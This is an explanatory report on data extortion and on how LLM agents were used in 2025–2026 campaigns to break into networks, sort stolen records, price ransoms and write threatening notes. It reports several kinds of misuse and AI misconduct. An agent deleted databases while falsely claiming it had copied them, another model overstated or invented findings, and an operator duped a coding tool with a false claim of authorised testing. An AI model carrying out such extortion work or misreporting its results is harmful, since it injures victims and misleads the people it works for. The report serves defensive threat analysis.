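# AI in data extortion after a break-in: sorting stolen files, setting ransoms and writing demands

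## How stolen data is turned into a ransom payment

Data extortion is the crime of stealing an organisation's data and demanding money not to publish or sell it. Some gangs also lock the victim's computers by encrypting them. The theft itself earns nothing, so three tasks remain. Data triage is sorting the stolen files to find those that are valuable or damaging to the victim. Ransom pricing is choosing a sum based on an estimate of what the victim can and will pay. Extortion messaging is writing the ransom note and the negotiation messages that follow. Together, these tasks are the monetisation work of an extortion, and until recently people did nearly all of it by hand.

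Since 2025 some criminals have used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of the work of turning stolen data into a ransom payment, most notably in a campaign run with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. How much this changes depends on how well gangs managed without LLMs. The best evidence of that comes from the internal chats of several gangs, which outsiders have leaked.

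### One company, from break-in to payment

Ostrey Valves is an invented company with 400 staff and revenue of $80 million a year. An employee installs pirated software at home, and a program hidden inside it copies the passwords saved in the browser, including the one for Ostrey's remote-access system. The thief sells that password in a batch with thousands of others. An access broker, a criminal who buys and sells access to company networks, checks that the password works and resells it to a gang, which logs in. This first entry into a victim's network is called initial access.

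Nobody had singled Ostrey out. Cloudflare's *Black Basta's blunder* (2025), an analysis of one gang's leaked chats, describes gangs choosing victims by looking for well-funded enterprises in a list of machines that other criminals have already compromised. Gangs can also break in without buying a password. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) covers the ransomware cases that Google's Mandiant consultants handled in 2025, and traces a third of the break-ins to confirmed or suspected exploitation of software flaws, mostly in common firewalls and remote-access products.

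Once inside, the intruders map Ostrey's network, take over accounts with broader access and move from machine to machine until they reach the file servers and the backups. They copy out 600 gigabytes, nearly everything they can reach, because that is quicker than choosing which files to take. They may then encrypt the machines. The work so far is technical, and a spy would do much of it the same way.

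The next steps are specific to extortion. One member of the gang searches the 600 gigabytes of stolen data for the files Ostrey would least want made public. Another looks up the company's revenue and sets the demand at $800,000. Ostrey's managers find a note directing them to a chat page, where the gang's negotiator sends a few files as proof of the theft and sets a deadline. After some days of haggling, the negotiator offers a discount, and Ostrey pays $550,000 in cryptocurrency. If Ostrey had refused, the gang would have put the files on its leak site, a web page where a gang names its victims and publishes what it stole.

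Real cases are less orderly. A gang may check a company's revenue before deciding whether to go deeper into its network, so it can start setting the ransom before it has stolen any files. It may also still be sorting files during the negotiation. Sometimes more than one group is involved. *Money Over Morals*, a study of the Conti gang by Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), describes a franchise in which operators write the malware and run the payment and leak sites, while affiliates rent the malware, break in and usually negotiate with the victim. The study found 17 payments to Conti that the recipients had immediately divided by a fixed percentage, most commonly 20% for the operators and 80% for the affiliate.

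### From locked computers to theft alone

Strictly speaking, ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key, but the word is also used more loosely. In *Global ransomware group negotiator*, the US Department of Justice applies it to intrusions that steal data, encrypt it, or both. A count of "ransomware victims" can therefore include companies whose data was stolen but not encrypted.

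Double extortion combines the two threats. The victim faces one charge for the key and another for a promise to delete the stolen data and not publish it. Conti adopted this early, and journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2022), explains that a company able to restore its systems from backups might still pay to keep the breach quiet. But when British police disrupted the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had not deleted the data even of victims who had paid, according to *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

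Backups have since got better. According to figures from the security firm Unit 42, cited by Sadayappan and colleagues, nearly half of ransomware victims restored their systems from backup in 2024, up from 11% in 2022. In Sadayappan and colleagues' own cases, suspected data theft accompanied 77% of ransomware intrusions in 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. Those percentages exclude cases in which criminals stole data without encrypting anything, so they understate how much extortion as a whole now relies on theft. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) reports that theft alone is slowly gaining ground on double extortion because criminals who encrypt have to maintain tools and manage keys, and are easier to detect, yet gain little extra leverage over a victim with sound backups.

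Monetisation work matters more to a gang that has only copied files than to one that has stopped production. A gang that has stopped Ostrey's production line does not need to know what is in Ostrey's files, because the shutdown already puts pressure on the company to pay. A gang that has only copied the files has nothing else to bargain with. It can bluff, and the bluff may work, since victims are often unsure what was taken. But a specific threat should be more persuasive than a vague one, and someone has to read the files to make it specific.

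### Sorting, pricing and negotiating by hand

A Ukrainian researcher leaked Conti's chats in February 2022, after the gang had declared its support for Russia's invasion. The main set contains about 168,000 messages. Black Basta's chats leaked three years later, and *Black Basta exposed* (2025) counts 197,000 messages from 80 chatrooms. Both leaks are rich sources, but they are not independent, because Black Basta's leader had earlier worked at Conti, according to Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025). Habits common to both gangs may therefore be those of one circle of Russian-speaking criminals rather than of extortion gangs in general.

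Pricing is the best documented of these tasks, and the methods were crude. Conti often set its demands as a percentage of the victim's annual revenue. In October 2021 one member told his manager that the gang urgently needed subscriptions to Crunchbase Pro and ZoomInfo, which are commercial databases of companies' earnings and executives. eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks* and SecurityWeek both describe Black Basta researching victims in the same way, and SecurityWeek adds that the ZoomInfo profiles helped the gang decide how much to demand. GuidePoint Security still calls this the common method in 2026.

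The percentage varied. Conti and another gang, Hive, typically demanded about 1% of a victim's revenue, according to *Conti and Hive ransomware operations* (2022), a Cisco Talos study of their negotiations with victims. *Behind the Curtains of the Ransomware Economy* (2022), a Check Point Research report that draws on the Conti leak, puts the range at 0.7% to 5%. For Ostrey, that means $560,000 to $4 million. A range that wide leaves most of the decision open, and both gangs treated the first figure as an opening bid, which they cut quickly and often several times.

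The gang often already had the information that would have narrowed the range. In December 2021 Conti was negotiating with an American distributor of powersports equipment, and had a friendly contact at a firm that negotiates for victims. He said the board would pay no more than $1 million, but advised the gang to search the documents for insurance papers and bank statements, which might justify asking for more. Apparently nobody had yet searched the stolen files for this most obvious evidence of what the victim could afford, although the two sides were already discussing a sum.

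Revenue can also mislead about who will pay, and sales databases don't record how much pressure a stoppage would put on a company. The Gentlemen is a gang that emerged in 2025 and whose internal chats were leaked in May 2026. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) describes one member telling another, as they chose targets, that a utility with $20 million in revenue can be a better victim than a manufacturer with $200 million if a stoppage would put the utility under more pressure.

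Sorting stolen files was the weakest part of the business. RUSI's commentators, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl, describe gangs that used automated scripts to copy entire databases and ended up with huge amounts of unsorted material, which they lacked the staff, the knowledge and often the English to review. Getvisibility (2025), a data-security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, found that Black Basta members took shortcuts, searching by department and looking for legal, personnel and financial documents. Such searches will find a folder marked "Legal" but not the one damaging email in somebody's archive. A message that Conti sent to a victim in January 2022 was similarly limited. It gave the volume of the theft, more than 180 gigabytes, and a few folder names, such as those for personnel and accounting, all of which a person could copy from a directory listing without opening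 a file.

A gang could do far better by assigning a capable person to the job. Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian living in Moscow, worked for Karakurt, a group run by former Conti leaders. CyberScoop reports that the group extorted payments from more than 54 companies with his help. He specialised in victims who were slow to pay. ITPro's *Ransomware negotiator sentenced for role in major cyber crime group* describes him analysing stolen data, researching the companies and exploiting the most personal material he could find, so one person did all the work of turning the data into money. At a children's healthcare company, he used patients' health records as leverage. When the company did not pay, he urged his partners to leak or sell the records. A US judge sentenced him to 102 months in prison. The healthcare case shows that reading stolen files thoroughly can strengthen a gang's threat, but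 the victim can still refuse to pay.

Messaging took more people. According to Insurance Business' *Ransomware gangs are a dark mirror of legitimate marketing organizations*, Conti's negotiation team talked to victims, bargained over the ransom, wrote the leak-site posts and handed over the decryption software after payment. Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us* also lists deal closers and negotiation trainers. Krebs on Security found in the gang's chats that managers staggered shifts so that someone could answer victims at any hour. When its own staff were not enough, the gang sought outside help, and one member boasted of a journalist who would help intimidate victims for 5% of the payout.

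None of these people cost much. Gray and colleagues reproduce a budget that one Conti manager sent to the gang's head, covering 81 staff at $146,294 a month. Four of them worked on open-source intelligence, meaning research from public and commercial sources, for a combined $9,000 a month, or $2,250 each. That is small compared with ransoms that could run to millions, so if gangs left stolen files unread, wages were probably not the reason. More likely they could not find enough people who read business English well, understood what they were reading and could be trusted with it, a shortage that an LLM might plausibly relieve.

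The Gentlemen's chats, which run from November 2025 to April 2026, show a gang partway through the shift to AI. Its members still looked up revenue on ZoomInfo and used the translation site Reverso for their English, but Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) also quotes a message recommending ChatGPT and Claude for help with negotiating. One member proposed renting graphics processors and running Qwen, a Chinese model, over hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Analysts disagree about how far this plan got. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) concludes that it remained an idea, and quotes a member admitting he did not know how to do it. Ransom-ISAC's timeline lists the gang as renting a processor for data analysis in April 2026, but even if that is right, it does not show that the gang sorted the files. In the one negotiation whose figures leaked, the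 gang asked for $250,000 and got $190,000, a result that Conti's staff could have achieved in 2021 without these AI tools.

### Two meanings of "post-compromise"

Security writers use "post-compromise" for everything after initial access, which includes two different kinds of work. Sadayappan and colleagues use it for the deployment of ransomware inside a network, a technical step. Gray and colleagues write of affiliates "managing negotiations post-compromise", which is monetisation work. The claim that AI helps attackers mostly post-compromise could therefore mean that it helps intruders move through Ostrey's network faster, or that it reads Ostrey's contracts for them afterwards. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second, and a company would defend itself differently in each case.

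Researchers who want to know which stages AI assists often start with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. An analyst can match each of an intruder's actions to an entry and count the entries. Other researchers test the models directly. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) test, a model solves a hacking puzzle by finding a hidden string, the flag. In a cyber range, an AI agent attempts a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network. These tests are ultimately meant to inform estimates of uplift, which is how much better, faster or cheaper an attacker does with AI than without it. The comparison depends on the stage. For breaking in, it is with a skilled intruder or a password bought from a broker. For triage, it is with a person such as Zolotarjovs sorting the files himself or, more often, with no triage at all.

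Capturing a flag, or taking control of a simulated server, corresponds to the point at which the gang has free access to Ostrey's network. Lyne and MacColl argue that criminals have never lacked this kind of access. When the Cl0p gang used a single flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, it seems to have struggled to manage them all. Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter first "downstream from the point of access", in exploiting data that gangs already hold. They base this on the history of the business rather than on measurements, and they say that few gangs have yet adopted AI in this way. If gangs have plenty of access but too few people to read what they steal, tests of breaking in may miss the place where AI helps criminals most.

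## What AI companies reported about the 2025 campaigns

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the fullest account from 2025 of a criminal using an LLM to make money from stolen data. Its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an operation the company calls GTG-2002, in which one person used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and demand money for keeping it private. Claude Code can run commands as well as suggest them, so the operator could use it directly on a victim's network.

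### One operator and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic said the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The company did not say how many lost data or received a demand. The technology site Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months, so there may be more victims. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the culprit appeared to be an individual outside the United States.

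The break-ins used familiar methods. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords inside the networks it reached, and disguised the operator's tools so antivirus software would not recognise them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a later report on a different campaign, adds that the GTG-2002 operator began with remote-access connections that were already compromised. Criminals could buy such access long before Claude Code existed, but one person would have struggled to exploit so much of it by hand.

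The operator encrypted nothing, so every demand rested on the threat of publication.

### From stolen files to a demand

The ransom note and planning documents in Anthropic's account are all simulations. The full report's caption could lead readers to think that Claude wrote the note, but the company's summary page, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), states that Anthropic staff created it for demonstration after analysing files from the real operation. These exhibits indicate the kinds of content Anthropic found but not how well Claude wrote, so the company's direct descriptions are better evidence.

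According to those descriptions, Claude extracted thousands of individual records from several organisations' data, including addresses, bank details, social security numbers and medical records. It also extracted documents covered by ITAR, the American rules on exporting military technology. A simple script can find social security numbers by their format, but recognising that a technical document is export-controlled takes more understanding, unless it is labelled as such. Anthropic does not say what Claude missed, or whether anyone compared its selection with the full set of files.

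Claude also analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand. Conti's staff had apparently neglected this kind of evidence in at least one negotiation. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that some exceeded $500,000.

It is impossible to tell whether these were better prices, because Anthropic does not explain how Claude got from the accounts to a figure or give the victims' revenues. At Conti's typical rate of 1% of revenue, a human would have demanded the same $75,000 to $500,000 from organisations with revenues of $7.5 million to $50 million. If the victims were about that size, reading their accounts may have changed the demands little. It could have mattered more for the religious institutions and emergency services, which have no sales for a commercial database to record.

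For each victim, Claude also drew up what Anthropic calls a "profit plan", which compared three ways of making money from the stolen data: blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, or extorting the individuals whose records were in it. Anthropic's simulated example concerns an organisation with donors and an endowment. It lists the organisation's finances, salaries and donor records, gives the expected takings from each option, and recommends blackmailing the organisation first and trying other options if that fails.

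Extortionists such as Karakurt's Zolotarjovs weighed such choices before LLMs. The profit plans put the alternatives in one document and gave a value for each, but those values may be unreliable. The simulated plan includes an estimate of the chance that extortion would succeed, and Anthropic does not say what Claude could have based it on.

Claude then wrote the ransom notes, which appeared on victims' computers as they started up. Each note contained exact financial figures, the number of employees and threats citing the regulations of the victim's industry. It set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties for delay, and gave a contact address created for that victim. Anthropic's simulated note to a defence manufacturer lists the stolen material by category, names the kinds of regulators, competitors and news outlets that would receive it, and describes the likely damage to the company.

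Deadlines and offers of proof were already routine. The link between particular files and particular consequences stands out compared with Conti's bare list of folder names. Making that link requires knowing which agency would care about an export-controlled drawing and what that agency could do to the company. Without AI, a criminal abroad would have needed a good knowledge of American regulation, or an adviser who had it.

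Anthropic's evidence on extortion messaging covers only the opening note. One of its simulated documents includes negotiation advice, but the company does not report any negotiations or describe what happened after any victim replied.

### What the operator decided and what Claude decided

Anthropic writes that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take and how to frame the demands. But the operator had settled a good deal beforehand in a file of standing instructions, which Claude Code can read in every session. The operator used it to set out preferred attack methods and priorities among targets, and to claim falsely that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic describes the file as a guide to the operator's preferences that still left Claude Code real choices.

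The simulated exhibits suggest that the operator gave more direct orders too. In one, the operator tells Claude to turn access into money, set up anonymous channels for extortion and move on to the next victim. In another, about a government financial institution, the operator asks Claude to locate the institution's financial systems and obtain citizens' records. If these exhibits are faithful to the originals, the idea of extortion came from the operator, who also named the kind of data to look for in at least one case.

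Claude's part in the extortion was to pick out records, work out the ransom, choose which threats to make and write the notes. Anthropic does not say whether the operator changed the figures or edited the notes before using them. A plan that sets out several options and recommends one is normally written for someone else to choose from, which suggests that the operator made the final decision.

Anthropic's accounts of this division of labour differ in emphasis. In August Klein told The Verge, in an interview quoted by OODAloop, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both can be true if the operator gave the directions and Claude carried them out at every stage. Each emphasis suited its context, since Klein was presenting GTG-2002 as something new, while Anthropic was later using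 it as a baseline from which a newer campaign had escalated.

Who made the final decisions matters less for judging uplift than it might seem. A gang's leader also gives orders and leaves the reading and writing to staff. If Claude did that work to a usable standard, the operator gained something like a small team.

### Profiles built from stolen passwords

A smaller case in Anthropic's August report involves sorting stolen data before a break-in. Password-stealing programs, like the one on the Ostrey employee's home computer, send back what they steal in files called stealer logs. A member of a Russian-language hacking forum demonstrated a system that used Claude to analyse these logs. The system used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting LLMs to other software and data.

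The system sorted the websites each victim visited into categories, such as social networks and games, ranked them by how often the person went there, and used the results to build a profile of the person's habits and interests. Anthropic concludes that such profiles would let criminals target later attacks more precisely. That is plausible, because a criminal with thousands of logs needs to know which few are worth pursuing. For a company like Ostrey, such sorting could determine whether anyone notices that one of the stolen passwords opens a corporate network.

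The evidence is thin, though. Anthropic does not say how many logs the system processed or identify any attack that followed. The forum post was a demonstration, and people who post demonstrations want to impress. One sentence in the case description, about refining ways to evade detection, also appears word for word in the report's account of a malware developer, so it may not describe this person.

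### Sorting stolen data for espionage

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved each escalation.

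The group's aim was espionage, so it set no ransom and wrote no ransom demand. But spies also have to find what is useful in the data they steal, and Anthropic reports that Claude worked most independently at this stage. In an attack on one technology company, the group had Claude query databases, extract data, identify proprietary information and categorize the results by intelligence value.

In Anthropic's example of the work on one database, Claude spent two to six hours, finishing by sorting the results by sensitivity and usefulness and writing a summary. A person then took 5 to 20 minutes to review the findings and approve what the group would take, or about one minute of human work for every 20 of Claude's. These times cover technical steps as well as sorting, and Anthropic offers them as an illustration, not a measurement. They still suggest that the group's own people had little reading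 to do.

The database in Anthropic's example held user accounts and scrambled passwords, which are valuable because they may open other systems. An extortionist would look instead for whatever would hurt the victim most if it became public. Product designs could serve both purposes, but an executive's embarrassing email is likely to matter far more to the extortionist. An AI's success at sorting data in Anthropic's example is therefore only partial evidence that it could sort files for extortion.

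Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. Anthropic gives no error rate but mentions passwords that did not work and "critical discoveries" that turned out to be public information. The group had to check all of Claude's results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Mistakes about passwords are easy to catch, because an intruder can try the passwords. Checking Claude's assessment that a document is damaging requires somebody to read it and know what is already public, which is the work the criminal wanted to avoid. A threat to publish something already on the victim's website would also make the thief look foolish. But an extortionist can tolerate more mistakes than a spy can, because a victim who does not know exactly what was stolen may pay even if the note is partly wrong.

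Anthropic mentions no invented findings in its account of GTG-2002, although the operator used the same tool only months earlier. It seems more likely that Anthropic did not look for such errors or did not report them than that Claude made fewer. Some of the "exact" financial figures in the ransom notes may therefore have been wrong. Later models may make fewer such errors than those of 2025.

### How much outsiders can check

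Many security researchers doubted the November report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) describes critics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the incident or made it up. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, called both this report and the company's previous one odd. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers the dispute over how much Claude did without human help.

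A central complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the tools used or the addresses of the attacker's computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish them so that other organisations can tell whether the same attacker has been in their systems. According to CyberScoop, Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence that pointed to China.

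The August account of GTG-2002 also omits technical indicators. Anthropic says it banned the accounts, began building a classifier to detect similar activity, and shared the indicators with partners. It does not always withhold such details, since the same report includes a ransomware seller's dark-web address and email.

Indicators would help to confirm the break-ins but would reveal little about the monetisation work. To judge that, outsiders would need a real ransom note, the victim's real accounts and the files that Claude had passed over, all of which victims have good reason to keep private. Anthropic has the record of what Claude did, including the demands it drafted, but cannot tell from it whether anybody paid. Its August report lists no payments, and Gizmodo found it unclear how many victims had paid or how much. There is therefore no evidence that Claude's tailored notes earned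 more than Conti's cruder ones.

Anthropic also has an interest in making its model look powerful and its monitoring look effective. But Anthropic admits in both reports that criminals or spies used its product for serious attacks, and a company is less likely to invent something so embarrassing. It is reasonable to believe that the GTG-2002 operator used Claude to sort stolen files, set ransoms and write demands. Anthropic's claims about how well Claude did this work deserve less trust. For instance, it writes that Claude calculated "optimal" ransom amounts, but nobody can know that an amount was optimal without knowing how victims responded.

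A few selected cases also can't establish how common the practice was. Anthropic's later figures for 832 banned accounts and its September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*, provide more direct evidence.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft found

Anthropic wrote that its cases probably reflected how criminals use all the leading models. Other companies' 2025 reports offer little evidence that this is true of monetisation.

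OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* in June 2025 and an update under the same title in October. Neither report describes anyone using ChatGPT to sort a victim's stolen files, set a ransom or write an extortion note. The hacking cases in both involve malware, coding help, technical research and phishing emails. OpenAI labels some of this "LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity", meaning technical steps such as extracting passwords from a browser or repairing code that alerts the attacker to a new victim. In the October update, OpenAI says attackers were mostly fitting AI into their existing ways of working, and that it had found no sign of its models giving them new offensive capabilities.

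The closest thing to extortion messaging in OpenAI's reports is fraud. Scammers who probably worked from Cambodia pasted messages that seemed to come from their targets into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation as an invented character. A ransom negotiator also has to keep a reluctant person talking until they pay. But a scammer has to win the target's trust, while an extortion victim knows from the start that the other side is a criminal.

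Google reported a closer parallel to sorting stolen data, again in espionage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, trying to build a "Data Processing Agent" with Google's model Gemini. It was meant to turn plain-language questions into searches of sensitive personal data, so that a user could ask who owned a phone number, where somebody had travelled, or which people shared some characteristic. An extortionist could use such a tool to search a stolen customer database without knowing how to write the queries. Google disabled the accounts and does not say whether the tool worked.

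Other cases in Google's report involve simpler searches. One piece of malware used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for passwords and similar secrets. Another, which Russian state hackers deployed against Ukraine, used an LLM to generate commands for copying office documents from particular folders. The LLM did not read the documents, so somebody still had to sort them.

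Google also studied advertisements for AI tools on criminal forums. The advertised uses included fake images, malware, phishing, research, coding help and exploiting software flaws, and nearly every notable tool supported phishing. Google's list includes nothing for sorting stolen files, pricing ransoms or negotiating. This is some evidence that demand for such tools was low in 2025, because sellers advertise what they expect customers to want, but it is weak evidence because a general-purpose chatbot can do these tasks. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group's follow-up on the last quarter of 2025, reports productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development.

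Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) includes "ransomware negotiations" in a diagram of about 20 ways AI can strengthen conventional cyberattacks. The discussion around the diagram gives no example and doesn't indicate how often this happens.

Cases may be scarce because few criminals had tried this, or because they did the work where no AI company could see it, for instance by running a model on rented hardware, as one member of The Gentlemen proposed. AI companies also have difficulty recognising monetisation work. OpenAI notes that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translations, that could be innocent or criminal depending on the context. An auditor or a lawyer could also ask a chatbot to summarise a company's accounts or pick out its most sensitive contracts. GTG-2002 was conspicuous because the operator used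 the same tool to break into the networks. A chatbot's maker would have much less to notice if a gang bought access to a network, copied the files without AI and only then used the chatbot.

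## Break-ins recorded in attackers' own logs, and what they earned

Coding agents such as Claude Code store a record of each session on the machine where they run. Anyone with access to that machine can read what the attacker asked for and what the model did, without relying on the AI company to report it. In 2026 security researchers published four cases based on such records or on captured commands and malware. AI helped with the break-in in all four, but researchers have confirmed a payment in only one, and they found no sign that AI helped obtain it.

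Most of these researchers work for firms that sell protection against such attacks. Gambit Security, a startup which reported two of the cases, described one of them in a press release about raising $61 million. Readers also see only the parts of the logs that the firms chose to publish. Still, in two cases a second firm worked from attackers' files and described much the same activity. Anthropic's 2025 reports did not allow that much checking.

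### The Mexican government breach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into at least nine Mexican government bodies and copied data including 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit Security reconstructed the campaign from the attacker's logs and attributes it to one person. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report, says that Claude Code produced 5,317 commands on the victims' systems from 1,088 prompts. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) also draws on data from the attacker's infrastructure and finds that Claude helped at several stages.

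The attacker used Claude Code for the hands-on work and a 17,550-line program for analysis. The program took data from 305 servers inside the federal tax authority and sent it to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which returned 2,597 reports.

Press accounts differ on what those reports were about. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the attackers used ChatGPT to make sense of stolen documents. If so, they sorted stolen data on a scale that no gang is known to have managed by hand. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* says the reports explained how the government's servers were set up.

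Gambit's findings support Hackread. SOCRadar lists what the program sent to the model: running processes, open ports, configurations, passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. Portnox, a network-security vendor that also reviewed Gambit's report, adds that the model scored each server on how useful it would be for moving further into the network. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, told Claims Journal (*Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*, 2026) that the reports listed the next internal targets and the credentials to use on them. None of this involves reading citizens' records. Live Science may have made its mistake because the attacker had also stolen the configuration data, which made "stolen data" accurate but misleading.

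The 2,597 reports, eight or nine per server, are therefore evidence that AI did technical work after a break-in, but not that it sorted stolen data. The taxpayer records probably needed little sorting anyway, since a tax authority already keeps them in labelled tables. A company's shared drive, with 20 years of contracts and emails in no particular order, is harder to sort.

The attacker used the citizens' records for what looks more like fraud than extortion. SOCRadar describes a service that looked up taxpayers in the live government systems and a second system that used the results to forge official tax certificates. Simpson suggested that the aim may have been to create false identities. SOCRadar mentions no ransom demand, sale of records or income. A forger might earn a good deal from convincing certificates and would have a strong reason not to alert the government with a ransom note,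 so the case is weak evidence on whether AI can help an extortionist get paid.

### A novice's ranking of his victims

The Ethiopian case was discovered when a friend of the malware researchers at OALABS found that someone was using the friend's server to attack other organisations. The friend downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* explains that the attacker had installed Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, on the server, so the directory held complete logs of more than 1,000 sessions, along with evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

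HEAL Security reports that Claude pulled invoices, financial records, personal data and cloud passwords from the victims. Claude also drafted a report for each company it broke into, with an estimate of the stolen data's value in dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The attacker then asked Claude to estimate the ransom value of data from several break-ins, and Claude ranked the companies by projected sums in a document titled "Goldmine".

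Of the four cases, this one comes closest to monetisation work, combining some triage with some ransom pricing. A beginner could have used the ranking to decide which of 14 companies to pursue first, but it would have helped less with what to do next. According to Help Net Security, the strategies the attacker eventually obtained were extortion, selling access or data, fraud through business email, and outright theft of funds. Criminals have used all of these for years, and a novice could have found the same list in a news article.

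No one knows whether the dollar figures were accurate. Such estimates can be checked only after someone pays or refuses to pay, and the researchers found nothing in the logs to confirm that the attacker had made money from the data or stolen any funds. The most valuable thing he took was a copy of an encrypted Bitcoin wallet from a machine holding close to 70 bitcoins. HEAL Security reports that he asked Claude to design a way to split the work of guessing its password across 14 machines he had already hacked. Cracking the wallet would have gotten him money more directly than any negotiation, which may be why he put effort into it.

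In the logs, the models objected mostly when the attacker turned to making money. OALABS counted ten policy violations across about 1,000 sessions, nine from Claude and one from Codex. The models often recognised that an authorised security test would not include selling the stolen data. The attacker asked for the break-in and the valuation in the same place, so the request for a valuation revealed the attacker's purpose.

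### JADEPUFFER and the missing key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what its author calls the first documented case of ransomware driven from end to end by an LLM. Michael Clark directs threat research at the cloud-security company Sysdig, whose team named the attacker JADEPUFFER. The team captured more than 600 pieces of code that the attacker had sent through a server running Langflow, a tool for building LLM applications. Clark mentions text planted for an intruder to read and a "jail" in which the system logged the attacker's files, which both suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy. The attacker's main target was a separate database server, which Clark describes as a real production system.

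There is good evidence that an LLM was directing the attack. The code was full of comments explaining why each step came next, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. When a login failed, a working 15-line correction followed in 31 seconds.

The "end to end" claim is harder to accept. The agent reached the database with an administrator's password, but Clark does not know where the password came from, and he could not see the operator's instructions. A person may well have picked the victim, supplied the password and asked for a ransom.

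The agent carried out the extortion badly. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in a new database table. The note, as Clark reproduces it, names no sum, so there is no sign of ransom pricing. The agent then deleted entire databases. In its comments, it called them "high-ROI" and claimed that it had already copied the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. If there was none, the attacker could not have published or returned the deleted data.

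According to Clark, the attacker also could not have restored the encrypted records. The code generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. A copy might still survive in the agent's session log, since the agent evidently read the output of its other commands, but nothing suggests that anyone planned to look for it there.

The payment address appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over 737 transactions, and its owner immediately moves every deposit elsewhere. Clark suggests that either the model invented the payment details and a stranger collects whatever arrives, or the operator controls the wallet. He cannot tell which, and he does not link any deposit to this attack.

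JADEPUFFER could have made money unless the wallet belongs to somebody else. A victim cannot know that the key is gone, and might pay before finding out. Losing the key would reduce earnings later, once word spread that paying achieved nothing. Ransomware gangs stopped making mistakes of this kind long ago, and fixing them would take a more careful operator rather than a cleverer model. Although JADEPUFFER is decent evidence that an AI agent acting alone could botch an extortion in mid-2026, it does little to show that such agents can't carry one out.

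### Cursor and a gang that was paid

On 27 August 2026 Gambit published a report on Russian-speaking hackers from a new ransomware group, Aurora, who had used the AI agent in Cursor, a code editor owned by SpaceX. Satter reported for Reuters that the victims included a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, Gambit counted ten victims between 8 April and 26 May. Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026) reports that the hackers were exposed because they left a server unsecured.

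The threat-intelligence firm CloudSEK (2026) published its own analysis at the same time, apparently of the same operator. It found an open directory containing the operator's command history, Cursor chats and encryption program. CloudSEK counts more than 20 compromised organisations in nine countries and says the operator got deep access to 17 of them.

Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped with technical steps. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these included scanning victims' networks, installing remote-access software and attacking the certificates that computers use to identify themselves, though the agent did not always succeed. CloudSEK found detailed attack plans in Russian. Neither source describes the AI reading stolen files, choosing a ransom or writing to a victim. The operator packed files into 50-gigabyte batches and stole them, much as Ostrey's intruders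 did.

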